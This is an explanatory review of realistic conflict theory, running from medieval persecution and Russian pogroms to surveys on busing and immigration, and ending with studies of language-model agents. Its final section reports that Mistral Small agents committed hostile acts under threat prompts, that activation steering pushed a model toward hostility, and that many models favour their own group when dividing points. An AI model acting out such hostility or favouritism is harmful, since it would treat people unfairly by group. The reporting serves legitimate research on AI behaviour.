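The Shepherds' Crusade of 1320 shows how scarcity could lead to violence. In 1315 the French crown let Jews return to the kingdom on condition that they act as moneylenders and fiscal agents. Harvests then failed repeatedly until 1321. Bands of peasants attacked royal castles in the north and moved south, where they persecuted Jews in Toulouse, Albi and other towns. The king tried to protect the Jews but could not prevent massacres where his authority was weak. Contemporaries reported that people who owed Jews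 money had urged the attackers on. By attacking the lenders, the rebels also attacked a source of the king's revenue.

The size of the effect depends on how one counts events. Spain expelled its Jews in 1492 and Portugal in 1497, and each expulsion counts as a separate event in every affected city. Without these expulsions, the estimated effect falls by about half, to an increase from 2% to 2.5%. The year of an event can also differ between sources. Cologne, for example, decided in 1423 not to renew its Jews' permit and expelled them in 1424. Anderson and colleagues used five-year periods partly for this reason. With yearly data, the effect kept the same sign, but it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after they allowed for whatever affected all cities in a given year.

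After about 1600, cold summers no longer made persecution of Jews more likely. Stronger states and better grain trade are plausible reasons, but many Jews had moved east by then, and attitudes may also have changed. Food shortages therefore did not always lead to persecution. Much depended on whether those in power could still keep their promises to protect the minority.

### Debt and pogroms in the Russian Empire

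Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence*, studied pogroms from 1800 to 1927 in the Pale of Settlement, the western region of the Russian Empire to which the state had largely confined Jews. Crop failures on their own did not lead to pogroms. Pogroms broke out when economic shocks coincided with political turmoil, mainly in places where Jews dominated moneylending and the grain trade.

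Grosfeld and colleagues explain this by lenders' expectations of repayment. Suppose that a farmer owes 10 rubles and a bad harvest leaves him with 4. In settled times, the lender thinks there is a 90% chance that the farmer will pay in full next year, so waiting is worth 9 rubles to him, more than the 4 he could collect now. He waits, and both are better off. If revolution threatens, the lender may put the chance at 30%. Waiting is then worth only 3 rubles, so he demands the 4 immediately, which is all the farmer has. The harvest is equally bad in both cases, but the threat of revolution puts the two men in a zero-sum conflict.

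Grain traders faced the same difficulty because farmers and buyers could no longer credibly promise to pay later. A VoxEU column about the research reports that Jews' share of local grain traders strongly predicted pogroms when turmoil coincided with scarce and expensive grain.

A simple scapegoat theory predicts attacks on Jews after any misfortune, whatever their occupations. Grosfeld and colleagues conclude that their evidence does not fit this prediction. Ordinary realistic conflict theory does not predict the pattern well either. An early draft points out that minorities often choose trading and lending to avoid competing with the majority. The Paris School of Economics' *Which political and economic factors led to antisemitic pogroms* likewise describes these occupations as complementary to the majority's. The Sherifs' broader idea of functional relations fits the pattern better, because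 the same lender helps the farmer in one year and stands in his way in another.

The places with the most Jewish lenders could have been the most dangerous for reasons other than debt, since lenders may have had more to steal and their occupations made them conspicuous. The dispute over repayment also does not explain why a mob would attack a lender's neighbours, who had lent nothing. The VoxEU column calls widespread antisemitism a prerequisite for the pogroms. Realistic conflict theory would need to trace that hatred to an earlier conflict of interest, but medieval hatred of Jews had several sources, and religious accusations were prominent among them.

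### Trade that was hard to seize

The economist Saumitra Jha studied a case where complementary occupations seem to have protected people for centuries. Medieval Muslim merchants had advantages in Indian Ocean trade, partly because the pilgrimage to Mecca brought together buyers and sellers from many countries. Hindus in Indian port towns supplied goods and credit but could not easily replace the Muslims' overseas connections.

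In a 2013 article, Jha compared these medieval ports with other Indian towns. Although the ports had more mixed populations, they were about a fifth as prone to Hindu-Muslim riots from 1850 to 1950, and still about half as prone from 1950 to 1995. By 1850 Europeans had long since ended the Muslim merchants' dominance at sea, so the trade itself cannot have kept the peace. Jha credits local institutions that grew up around it, such as organisations that helped members of the two religions do business together.

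Ports may also have attracted tolerant people or become richer than inland towns, and either could explain the difference. Jha tried to address this by using natural harbours to predict which towns became trading ports. Tolerance cannot have created the harbours, but a harbour can change a town in many ways besides bringing its Hindus and Muslims together.

Doing work that complements the majority's probably protects a minority better when violence would end the benefits of that work than when attackers can take them. A mob in medieval France could burn a lender's records, and a ruler who expelled Jews could take over their property. Driving away a Muslim merchant in an Indian port, however, would have destroyed the connections that made him valuable. In the cotton South, white labourers had little economic reason to hold back because they could hope for higher wages if black workers left,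 but landowners needed the labour.

Hard times can also endanger people who are neither rivals nor trading partners. Lombardi and Mriziq cite Edward Miguel's finding that droughts and floods in rural Tanzania led to more killings of alleged witches, typically elderly women killed by their own relatives. Realistic conflict theory does little to explain these killings because it concerns relations between groups, and the victims belonged to the in-group, even if they could be seen as competing for the household's food.

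### Fear of shortage in societies without states

All the victims described so far lived under governments that protected or failed to protect them. To see whether scarcity leads to war where there is no state, the anthropologists Carol and Melvin Ember (1992) compared 186 mostly preindustrial societies from around the world. Coders read descriptions of each society by anthropologists and other observers, then judged how often it fought and what threatened its food supply.

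The Embers found that societies with a history of unpredictable disasters that destroyed food, such as droughts, floods and locusts, fought more often. This pattern was clearest among societies without states. Chronic shortage did not predict war in the same way. Societies that taught children to mistrust others also fought more, though this relation was weaker. The Embers concluded that people mostly went to war out of fear, trying to secure resources before the next disaster. The victors almost always took land or other goods, which is consistent with this explanation.

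Suppose two villages each harvest an average of 10 units of grain a year. One harvests 10 every year, which is barely enough, and its people know how to live on it. The other usually harvests 14 but gets only 2 in one year out of three, without warning. According to the Embers, the second village is more likely to raid a neighbour, perhaps in a year when its own stores are full. A study that compared only average supplies would find no difference between the two.

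The results support part of realistic conflict theory, since groups fought over goods that only one group could hold, and expected scarcity mattered as well as actual scarcity. However, they provide little evidence about enmity.

Fear is also hard to code. Few observers asked people how afraid they were, so researchers often have to infer fear from past disasters. Many anthropologists arrived after colonial governments had suppressed local warfare, so their descriptions of it rely on memories. War can cause mistrust as well as result from it, and it can ruin food supplies. Neighbouring societies may share a climate and customs of fighting, in which case 186 societies provide fewer than 186 independent tests.

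### Wounds in prehistoric California

Skeletons provide evidence of violence from before written descriptions. In 2016 the archaeologist Mark Allen and his colleagues published a study of thousands of burials from central California, dating from roughly 1,500 to 200 years ago. They counted wounds from sharp weapons, such as arrow points in bone, and skull injuries from blunt blows. They compared how common these injuries were in each area with how much plant growth the area supports and how politically complex its people were, according to later observers.

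Allen and colleagues found that sharp wounds were more common in areas with less plant growth. Political complexity predicted these wounds less well, which counts against the idea that hunter-gatherers seldom fought before they had powerful leaders. The Sherifs had relied on a similar idea in rejecting the scarcity claim. Blunt injuries to the skull were related to neither factor, and Allen and colleagues suggested that they may come from another kind of violence, at close quarters.

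Bones preserve evidence of only some violence. An arrow that kills by piercing the stomach may leave no mark on the skeleton, and a man who dies on a distant raid may not be buried at home. These gaps would bias a comparison between areas only if they were larger in some areas than in others. A wound also does not show whether the attacker came from another group. Arrow wounds suggest fighting between groups more strongly than head injuries do, but an archer can shoot a member of his own village.

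The measure of food also has problems. Allen and colleagues estimated plant growth from modern satellite data, which cannot show which decades were bad a thousand years ago. In some areas, the food supply depended more on fish and acorns than on total plant growth. As with the Namibian herders, other differences between the areas could also explain the result, and a large number of skeletons does not rule them out.

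The Californian result seems to conflict with the Embers' finding, because low plant growth is closer to chronic shortage than to sudden disaster. The two may be compatible if poor areas also had more erratic food supplies, as is common in dry country. Researchers could check this by matching dated skeletons with tree rings, which record wet and dry years, to see whether arrow wounds were more frequent in decades of erratic rainfall than in decades of steadily low rainfall.

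## Surveys of prejudice and economic competition

Surveys let researchers ask people directly what they think of another group, whereas skeletons and crime records do not show what attackers thought of their victims. Surveys also offer a simple test of realistic conflict theory. If competition makes people hostile, those who stand to lose most to another group should be the most hostile toward it. Researchers can check whether this holds among people of similar age, schooling and region. The difficulty is deciding what each person stands to lose.

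### The dispute over school busing

In the 1970s American courts ordered some school districts to bus children to schools outside their neighbourhoods so that black and white children would study together. In polls cited by Armor (1976) in *Sociology and School Busing Policy*, 75% of white Americans opposed busing and 18% favoured it, although most supported integration itself. Black Americans were split, with 40% in favour and 47% opposed.

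Sears, Hensler and Speer (1979), in *Whites' Opposition to "Busing"*, used a 1972 national election survey to find out why white people objected to busing. They defined self-interest as a person's private material well-being, and counted white respondents as having a personal stake if they had children in the public schools, lived near largely white schools, or had heard that busing might come to their area. None of these made a significant difference to respondents' opinions of busing, while racial intolerance and political conservatism made a large difference. Later surveys had similar results. According to Green and Cowden (1992), in *Who Protests*, white people whom busing directly affected were no more likely than others to oppose it.

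Sears and his colleagues called their explanation symbolic racism, and competition plays no part in it. On this view, white children learn a dislike of black people along with ideals such as hard work and self-reliance. As adults they reject crude claims that black people are inferior, but they oppose policies they think reward people who fall short of those ideals.

The sociologist Lawrence Bobo analysed the same data and reached a different conclusion in *Whites' Opposition to Busing* (1983). He objected first to Sears's definition of self-interest. He pointed out that black voters opposed Ronald Reagan because they thought he was bad for black people in general, although few expected an immediate personal loss from his policies. A childless white man could likewise oppose busing because it threatened arrangements that favoured white people. Under Sears's definition this man has no stake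 in busing, so his opposition looks like prejudice, but under Bobo's he has much the same stake as the parents next door.

Bobo's second objection concerned the measure of intolerance, which added up the answers to eight questions. Some were about segregation and intelligence, some about government action against discrimination, and some about the civil rights movement. Bobo used factor analysis, a method for finding which answers tend to go together, and found three clusters instead of one. He then estimated each cluster's effect separately. The table gives his results for 1972. Each figure is the number of standard deviations by which opposition to busing rises when the factor rises by one standard deviation and the other factors stay the same.

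| Factor | With one intolerance scale | With separate scales |
|---|---|---|
| Busing under way or rumoured nearby | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Child in a public school | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Political conservatism | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Racial intolerance, all eight questions | 0.20 | |
| Support for segregation | | 0.01 |
| Opposition to government action | | 0.10 |
| Belief that black people's actions were violent or hurt their cause | | 0.03 |
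| Belief that civil rights leaders were pushing too fast | | 0.20 |

One question about the pace of change predicted opposition as well as the whole scale did, and support for segregation predicted almost nothing. In data from 1976, a direct measure of dislike for black people also had no significant effect. Bobo concluded that white people were defending their group's position and could do so without holding openly racist beliefs.

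The result is less decisive than it looks. People who say that civil rights leaders are pushing too fast may feel threatened, or they may dislike black people and find this a respectable way to say so. Bobo thought the first reading simpler. But he had also taken the questions about violent and harmful actions as signs of perceived threat, and these predicted nothing. Using separate scales raised the share of variation explained only from 12% to 15%. Bobo admitted that neither side could test whether white people's political complaints ultimately came from feelings they had learned in childhood.

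Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because a stereotype can grow out of an economic interest and then hide it. In *Familiarity Doesn't Breed Contempt*, Voss imagines a survey of white Americans in the time of slavery. Many would have described slaves as lazy and content, and a researcher using Sears's method might have concluded that slavery rested on inherited stereotypes, even though slave owners plainly profited from it.

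McClendon (1985), in *Racism, Rational Choice, and White Opposition to Racial Change*, tested a third explanation in a midwestern city. White people may have opposed busing simply because they thought it had too many drawbacks and achieved too little. This would help to explain why so many black Americans also disliked busing, which neither symbolic racism nor a white wish to protect white advantages can explain.

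Bobo expected personal stakes to affect people's actions more than their opinions. He cited a study of the movement against busing in Boston, in which a high proportion of the activists had children in school. That supports him only if parents were a smaller proportion of Boston's white population, which he does not report. Parents can also respond to a threat by moving their children to private schools. In the 1976 survey, white people with children in public schools were slightly less intolerant than others. Bobo suggested that contact had reassured them, but the most hostile parents may have already switched to private schools, and the survey would then have recorded them as having nothing at stake.

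### Comparing countries and hard times

If we assume that all members of a group share its interests, comparing those members does little to test the theory. A childless man and a parent in the same group have similar stakes, so we should expect them to hold similar opinions. Researchers therefore have to compare groups in different situations.

Quillian (1995), in *Prejudice as a Response to Perceived Group Threat*, used a survey of twelve European countries to compare prejudice toward immigrants and racial minorities. He assumed that people feel more threatened when the economy is doing badly and when the minority is large compared with the majority. These two conditions accounted for most of the difference between countries in average prejudice. They also slightly changed how strongly some personal characteristics were related to prejudice.

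Quillian's comparison supports the theory better than anything in the busing data, but it rests on only twelve country averages. Two random predictors would explain, on average, about 18% of the variation among twelve countries (2 divided by 11), so explaining most of it is well above chance but not overwhelming. Countries with many immigrants and weak economies also differ from others in their politics, newspapers and history. Quillian inferred the threat from economic and population figures, so his comparison doesn't show whether people in those countries felt threatened.

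Later comparisons gave different results. A study of twenty European countries in 2002 and 2003 found that neither a country's economic condition nor its level of immigration predicted attitudes there well. For the United States, The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises research for reporters, describes a review of polls from 1992 to 2012. The review found that opposition to immigration did not rise in the downturns of 1991–92, 2001 and 2008–10, but opinion on some issues became more negative after the bitter political debates of 1994–96 and 2006–07 and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In Canada between 1975 and 2000, however, people wanted less immigration when the national economy was weak. The evidence that hard times raise hostility is mixed, as it was for lynching.

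### Immigrants and jobs

Experiments can show whether the idea of competition changes attitudes, because the researcher decides who hears about it. Esses, Jackson and Armstrong (1998), in *Intergroup Competition and Attitudes Toward Immigrants and Immigration*, proposed an instrumental model of group conflict. In this model, people who see another group as competing for resources try to remove the competition, and hostile attitudes are part of that effort. For example, it is useful for a worried worker to believe that immigrants are dishonest or unskilled, because that would be a reason to keep them out.

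In experiments, Esses and colleagues led Canadian and American participants to see immigrants as a threat to their jobs, for instance by having them read that jobs were scarce, and the participants' attitudes toward immigrants became more hostile. Existing dislike of immigrants cannot explain the difference, because the researchers controlled who got this message. But participants who read a text linking immigrants to scarce jobs also learned whom to blame, so the experiments test scarcity and blame together. They cannot show how often people make that link on their own in ordinary life, or how long the effect lasts.

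Surveys of workers suggest that personal job competition has little to do with opinions about immigration. *Public Attitudes Toward Immigration* (Hainmueller and Hopkins, 2014) reviewed about 100 studies from more than two dozen countries. Research on job competition began with an economic model in which low-skilled immigrants lower the wages of low-skilled workers and raise those of skilled workers, whose labour becomes relatively scarce. Early studies seemed to confirm the model because Americans with less schooling and lower wages were more opposed to immigration.

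Those surveys had asked about immigration in general, but the model also predicts that skilled workers will object to skilled immigrants, who compete with them. In European data from 2003, people with more schooling were more favourable to every kind of immigrant, even if they were outside the labour force and had no wage to protect. An American survey experiment randomly varied whether the question concerned low-skilled or highly skilled immigrants. More educated respondents were more favourable to both, and people were no more opposed to immigrants with skills like their own than to others. In a third study, workers in twelve American industries, as different as meatpacking and finance, had similar preferences about whom to admit.

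The findings on taxes followed the same pattern. Richer Americans might oppose low-skilled immigrants because they expect to pay for the public services these immigrants use. One study found that the rich were less favourable to immigration in states with generous services and many immigrants. But when respondents in the experiment were asked specifically about low-skilled immigrants, rich and poor were equally opposed.

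One exception suggests that job competition matters where it is direct. In counties with many technology firms, high-tech workers were 7 to 10 percentage points more opposed to giving more visas to foreign technology workers than other workers were. The researchers had chosen this case because an effect was most likely there, and high-tech workers made up less than 5% of the American labour force. If 5% of workers are 10 points more opposed, average opposition rises by only half a point (0.05 × 10), so someone looking for the effect in a national survey would miss it.

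Immigration can also affect a person's finances in ways other than job competition. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2017), in *Self-interest, beliefs, and policy opinions*, asked people what economic, political and cultural consequences they expected from immigration, instead of inferring these from their skills. They concluded that earlier researchers had underestimated the role of economic self-interest. The objection is fair, because workers act on the effects they expect and may know nothing of an economist's model. But asking about expectations creates a new problem, since people who dislike immigrants may expect the worst from them as a result.

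### Gains and backlash in American cities

All these studies measure competition through workers' beliefs or a model's predictions. *Gifts of the Immigrants, Woes of the Natives* (Tabellini, 2019) instead estimates how immigrants actually affected local people's jobs. It covers 180 American cities between 1910 and 1930, when European immigration rose to very high levels and then collapsed.

He predicted each city's immigration from where earlier immigrants had settled. Immigrants go where there is work, so if he had just compared cities with many immigrants to cities with few, a booming city would have looked as though immigrants had made it rich. If 2% of all the Italians in the United States lived in a certain city in 1900, and 500,000 more Italians arrived over a decade, the method would predict 10,000 of them for that city, regardless of its economy. The First World War and the immigration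 laws of 1921 and 1924 then cut arrivals from some countries far more than from others, so cities received fewer immigrants for reasons unrelated to their own economies.

A 5-percentage-point rise in immigration, about the typical variation between cities, raised employment among American-born men by 1.4 points. Factories expanded, and many of these men moved into better jobs that immigrants could not get because of poor English or discrimination. Even in the occupations where immigrants competed most, American-born men were no more likely to be out of work.

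The political response was still hostile. Cities that received more immigrants cut taxes and spent less on services such as schools, sewers and refuse collection. Their voters turned away from the Democrats, the party most immigrants supported, and elected more conservative members of Congress, who were more likely to vote for the 1924 law that sharply limited immigration.

Tabellini traced this backlash to religion and language. Immigrants from Protestant and non-Protestant countries had very similar economic effects, but only Catholic and Jewish immigration led to spending cuts, more conservative representatives and support for the 1924 law. If voters had been responding to lost jobs, the immigrants' religion should have made no difference. The economist Irving Fisher said in 1921 that unrestricted immigration might be economically advantageous, but that the core of the problem was "one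 of race and eugenics".

The economic historian Claudia Goldin argued in 1994 that fear of unemployment was the main motive for the immigration laws of the 1920s, and Tabellini's figures do not quite refute her. He found that immigrants did not reduce Americans' employment on average, but voters in a recession may have believed that they did, and large numbers of immigrants had arrived around the recessions of 1907, 1913–14 and 1919. His wage data are also limited because the census did not yet record incomes. He assigned each man the typical 1950 income for his occupation, a method that cannot detect a pay cut within the same job. He also used factory wage records, which showed no significant fall, but he accepts that he cannot entirely rule out losses for particular groups.

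The difference between Protestant and Catholic newcomers is harder to explain away. A theory based on false beliefs about jobs would have to explain why voters blamed Italians for unemployment and not Swedes. Perhaps people who already disliked Catholics were more inclined to see them as competitors, in which case the hostility came first.

### Harm to oneself and harm to one's group

Most of these results fit a distinction between harm to oneself and perceived harm to one's group. Suppose that, in the villages that share a spring, one South villager has a deep well on his own land. If North takes more of the spring water, he loses nothing, so a theory of personal interest predicts that he will stay calm. But if he thinks of himself as a South villager, he may be as angry as the neighbour whose beans are dying.

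Survey respondents' views on immigration often follow their worries about the country more closely than their own finances. In American election surveys from the 1990s that Hainmueller and Hopkins review, people's own economic circumstances did little to predict their views on immigration, but those who were pessimistic about the national economy wanted less of it. European workers in growing industries were slightly more favourable to immigration, which also suggests that they looked beyond their own pay. Many of the national harms that people feared were cultural. In Europe in 2002, concerns about the country's culture and social life weighed two to five times as heavily in views on immigration as concerns about wages and taxes.

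*The Hidden American Immigration Consensus* (Hainmueller and Hopkins, 2012) reports an experiment in which Americans agreed to a surprising extent on which immigrants to admit. They preferred educated people in high-status jobs and were reluctant to admit people who had no plans to work, had entered without authorisation, or spoke no English. These preferences varied little with the respondent's own education, position in the labour market or general feeling about other groups. A shared idea of what is good for the country would explain this pattern better than self-interest, which should have produced more disagreement.

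Campbell's hypothesis was always about the interests of groups, so the failure of personal job competition to predict attitudes does not refute realistic conflict theory. The Sherifs' camps could not have separated personal from group harm, because every boy in the winning group got a knife. Bobo's *Prejudice as Group Position* later developed the group interpretation from the work of the sociologist Herbert Blumer, who saw prejudice as a sense of where one's own group stands, and ought to stand, in relation to others.

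Defining competition this broadly makes the theory harder to test, because almost any complaint about another group can count as a threat to one's own. If Americans disliked hearing Italian in the street, a defender of the theory could say, perhaps correctly, that two languages were competing for first place. "Competition" would then include the cultural dislike that rival theories were meant to explain. To keep the theory testable, researchers would need to identify what both groups want, and why they cannot both have it, before asking about hostility. This is easier to do for school places and jobs than for a national way of life.

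### Whether dislike comes first

Even a clear survey question about jobs does not show whether seeing competition leads people to dislike immigrants or the reverse. In a hypothetical town of 100, 40 people dislike immigrants for reasons unrelated to work. When asked whether immigrants take local jobs, 30 of these 40 say yes, as do 15 of the other 60. A survey would find that 30 of the 45 people who see competition dislike immigrants (67%), compared with 10 of the 55 who do not (18%). Competition would appear to cause the dislike, although in this town the dislike came first and made people more likely to see competition.

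Some evidence suggests that complaints about immigrants can stem from prejudice. In a 1994 Italian survey, researchers asked people what social problems either African or Eastern European immigrants caused, then asked about the character of the same group or the other one. People who blamed one group for social problems thought just as badly of the other. If the complaints came from rivalry with a particular group over jobs or housing, people should have thought worse of the group they blamed. Across Europe, people who overestimated the number of immigrants in their country were more opposed to immigration, but people who dislike immigrants may overcount them, as the Dutch shopkeepers seem to have overcounted immigrant businesses.

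Fear of competition and racial prejudice may both contribute to hostility toward immigrants. In *Not only Competitive Threat but also Racial Prejudice*, Gorodzeisky and Semyonov used a 2010 survey of 19 European countries and found that each was associated with negative attitudes toward immigrants, including white immigrants. They measured prejudice as prejudice against non-white minorities. A single survey cannot show whether the fear, the prejudice or something else came first.

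Schmidt-Catran and Czymara (2023), in *Political elite discourses polarize attitudes*, found that hostile talk about migrants among European politicians mainly affected voters on the right, while welcoming talk affected voters similarly across the political spectrum. They concluded that such talk and ideology mattered more than real-world conditions. This agrees with the American polls that moved after political fights and not after recessions. Politicians' talk about migrants can also supply the blame that the Sherifs' theory requires.

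A hostile survey answer does not mean that a person would harm anyone. Someone who wants fewer visas may wish immigrants no ill, and most white Americans who opposed busing never joined a protest. Actions can also have different causes from opinions, as Bobo suspected, so competition for jobs might matter more in attacks on hostels than in survey answers. Swiss citizenship votes are a little closer to behaviour than surveys are. Hainmueller and Hopkins describe towns where residents voted on individual applicants and rejected people from Turkey and Yugoslavia much more often than other Europeans. The gap grew sharply in the 1990s, when more people were arriving from those countries and the Swiss People's Party was campaigning on the issue, so researchers cannot use the votes to separate the effect of the number of newcomers from that of the campaign against them.

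A better test would follow the same people over time. Researchers could ask workers how they feel about immigrants before a local factory starts hiring immigrants, then ask again after some of the workers have lost their jobs. If hostility rose only among those who lost jobs, personal competition would be the most likely cause. If it rose throughout the town, perceived harm to the group would be a better explanation. If the people who later complained most about competition had already disliked immigrants before the hiring, that earlier dislike would explain much of their complaint.

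## Simulated conflicts between groups of language-model agents

Researchers cannot ethically make real neighbours feel threatened for days to see whether they attack each other, and surveys rarely show whether the threat or the dislike came first. Some researchers have therefore simulated people using language-model agents. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. A language-model agent is a program that uses such a model to decide what a simulated person does.

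### Building a simulated society

Researchers usually start by writing a short description of each agent, with details such as its age, job and personality. At each step, the program sends the model this description along with the agent's memories and surroundings, and prompts it for the agent's next action. The program then carries out the action and adds it to the agents' memories. Older computer simulations of conflict needed hand-written rules, such as "attack when food runs low", but here the model generates the behaviour.

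Researchers form groups of agents by adding text to their prompts. Many use an arbitrary label, as in Tajfel's minimal-group experiments. In *Truth or Tribe* (2026), an agent's in-group peer had a description similar to its own, and its out-group peer had a dissimilar one. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the labels named the model family that ran each agent. When the researchers attached false labels, the bias depended on the visible label, not the actual model.

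In simulations with language-model agents, researchers can change one sentence and leave everything else the same, which is impossible in a summer camp experiment like Robbers Cave. But the agents learn about a shortage or an enemy only through text, so the wording of that text can affect the result as much as the situation it describes.

### Threat in a town of 25 agents

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, compared realistic threats, which endanger a group's safety or resources, with symbolic threats, which endanger its values or traditions. They randomly split the 25 agents of a virtual town, including shopkeepers, students and an artist, into groups of 12 and 13. They told each agent only that it belonged to one group and that another existed.

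The researchers compared four conditions: no threat, realistic threat, symbolic threat, and both. In the realistic-threat condition, they repeatedly added statements to each agent's perceptions and memories that it felt a strong economic and physical threat from the other group. In the symbolic-threat condition, the statements concerned a threat to its values and traditions. Where a threat was absent, the statements denied it. The researchers ran ten three-day simulations of each condition, which produced about 527,000 actions in total.

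The agents ran on Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The researchers had first tried OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, but these models refused or produced no hostility. The results therefore come from a model that the researchers chose because it produced hostility.

A larger Mistral model classified each logged action as hostile or not hostile toward the other group. Another program detected hateful language in conversations. To measure in-group bias, the researchers copied an agent's current state and asked the copy whether its own group was more moral, trustworthy, competent and kind than the other. The original agent continued with no memory of the questions.

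The table gives the estimated effects. The columns use different scales, so only figures within a column are comparable.

| Factor | Hostile acts | Hateful language | In-group bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic threat | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Symbolic threat | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Adjustment when both are present | −0.15 | −0.28 | 0.07 |
| Non-hostile contact in the previous hour | −0.46 | 0.06 | |

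The figures for hostile acts are on a logarithmic scale. If the analysis coded an absent threat as 0 and a present one as 1, realistic threat alone raised the rate of hostile acts by 39% (e^0.33 = 1.39) and symbolic threat alone raised it by 17%. If it used −1 and 1, the rate was about 2.6 times the no-threat rate with realistic threat alone and about 1.9 times with symbolic threat alone. With either coding, adding symbolic threat to realistic threat barely changed the rate.

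Hostile acts were rare, however. The estimates imply about one hostile act per thousand actions across the town, but only about one in 19,000 for a typical agent, which suggests that a few agents committed most of them. The correlation between realistic threat and an agent's average rate of hostile acts was 0.05, so threat accounted for about 0.25% of the variation between agents, and personality probably accounted for far more.

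In-group bias in one hour predicted more hostile acts in the next (estimated effect 0.25), but hateful language did not (−0.05). Symbolic threat seems to have affected hostile acts only through bias, while realistic threat also had a direct effect. Bias also persisted from hour to hour, unlike hateful language.

Hateful talk may still be harmful. Agents who used more hateful language tended to commit more hostile acts, with a correlation of 0.80. The program that detected hateful language made many errors, which could hide a real link between hateful language and hostile acts from one hour to the next. The researchers assigned the threats but not the bias, so the link between bias and later hostility is only a correlation.

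The Sherifs expected hostility to become a norm, but the agents' hostile acts peaked early and then declined. Their threat statements never stopped, however. Non-hostile contact between groups also preceded lower hostility, whereas the Sherifs found that contact alone did not reduce it. But the agents chose this contact themselves, and it may have happened mostly when relations were already calmer.

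In 160 further runs, the researchers varied the groups' sizes and where they lived. Majority groups of 20 committed more hostile acts than minorities of five, especially when the groups lived apart, although nobody told the agents which group was larger. This result was clear for the town as a whole but not in the analysis of individual agents.

The experiment left out the competition for resources that, in realistic conflict theory, leads groups to feel threatened. The town had no shortage, and neither group was taking anything from the other. Instead, the threat statements supplied the feeling of threat and named the group to blame. One agent complained that the other group was "taking our homes". The statements did not mention homes, so the model probably drew this detail from what people write about such conflicts. The realistic-threat condition also combined economic and physical danger,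 so we cannot tell which one the agents were reacting to.

### Changing the model's internal state

Abdurahman and his colleagues also changed the model's internal calculations to see whether this affected its behaviour. Before picking the next word, a language model turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Researchers can record activations and look for patterns that go with a particular idea.

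To find such a pattern for realistic threat, the researchers had the model read 120 short stories in which another group endangered the reader's group, and 120 similar stories without the danger. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted the second average from the first. Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (4, 1) for the threatening stories and (1, 1) for the calm ones. The difference is (3, 0), which is scaled to a length of 1 to give the threat direction, (1, 0). A new story with activations (2, 5) has a score of 2 along this direction. A higher score means the model's state is closer to the one that threatening stories produce.

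The directions worked on 300 new stories of each kind. Realistic and symbolic threats had clearly different directions, so the model represented them separately.

Steering means adding a direction to the model's activations while it writes, without changing the text it reads. For example, adding twice the direction (1, 0) to the activations (2, 5) gives (4, 5). Abdurahman and his colleagues steered the model as it responded to everyday encounters, such as a member of the other group cutting into a queue and apologising. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 (friendly) to 5 (extremely hostile), with 2 as neutral and 3 as mildly hostile.

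| Direction added | Rating without steering | Rating with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility | 1.63 | 4.44 |
| Realistic threat | 1.31 | 1.59 |
| Symbolic threat | 1.33 | 1.70 |

The researchers computed the hostility direction by comparing the model's activations when they told it to respond with hostility and when they told it not to. The large change therefore shows that they could reproduce the effect of that instruction. They computed the threat directions from the model's activations on the statements they had given the agents in the town.

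Steering toward threat had small effects that were unlikely to be due to chance, but the average response stayed on the friendly side of neutral. Symbolic threat had a slightly larger effect than realistic threat, the reverse of the result in the town. Abdurahman and colleagues suggest that steering partly overwrites the model's information about the encounter. Stronger steering produced garbled text. The experiment is good evidence that the model represents threat internally and that this representation can affect its behaviour, but weak evidence that threat makes it hostile.

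### Labels, costs and observed behaviour

Language models can favour "us" over "them" even without a threat. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) asked 56 models to complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Almost all the models that had not been trained to follow instructions associated the in-group with good things and the out-group with bad ones, about as strongly as people do. Some instruction-trained models did too, but instruction training and more careful selection of the training text could reduce the bias.

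Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested fifteen OpenAI models and three from Anthropic in tasks where agents gave points to one another. Eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names played ten rounds, and each agent then divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. The agent could keep nothing in one version of the task, while in a second version it could keep points for itself instead of giving them away.

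The table gives some of the results. The label effect is the number of extra points the agent gave its own side just because it could see the groups' names. The history effect is the additional favouritism after ten rounds of play.

| Model | Label, no cost | Label, with cost | History, no cost | History, with cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
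| GPT-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The group label alone produced strong favouritism in many models when they could give without losing anything, but when giving left them with less, the label mattered much less and history mattered more. Part of this shift occurs because a model that already gives its own group nearly everything can hardly become more biased.

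Chen then wrote the histories instead of letting the agents create them. Agents that had seen their group treat both sides equally showed almost no favouritism. With all fifteen OpenAI models, agents that had seen their group favour the other side also favoured it. When an out-group member had been generous and an in-group member stingy, eleven models favoured the generous individual, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they have observed. This fits the Sherifs' emphasis on norms better than their emphasis on competition.

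The results also depended on wording. When Chen removed the sentence telling agents that they would receive nothing either way, the share of all-or-nothing splits fell from more than half to 25%. On GPT-4.1-mini, rewriting the task in plain prose reduced the effect of history from 3.77 to −0.10. In the nine stronger models that showed an effect of history, the effect persisted in every wording but varied in size.

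The newest models tested, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, divided the points almost evenly throughout these tests. Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies. However, Astra responded strongly when Chen gave it a written history in which the groups had become polarised, so a model that shows no bias in one setting may still be biased in another.

### Humans as the out-group

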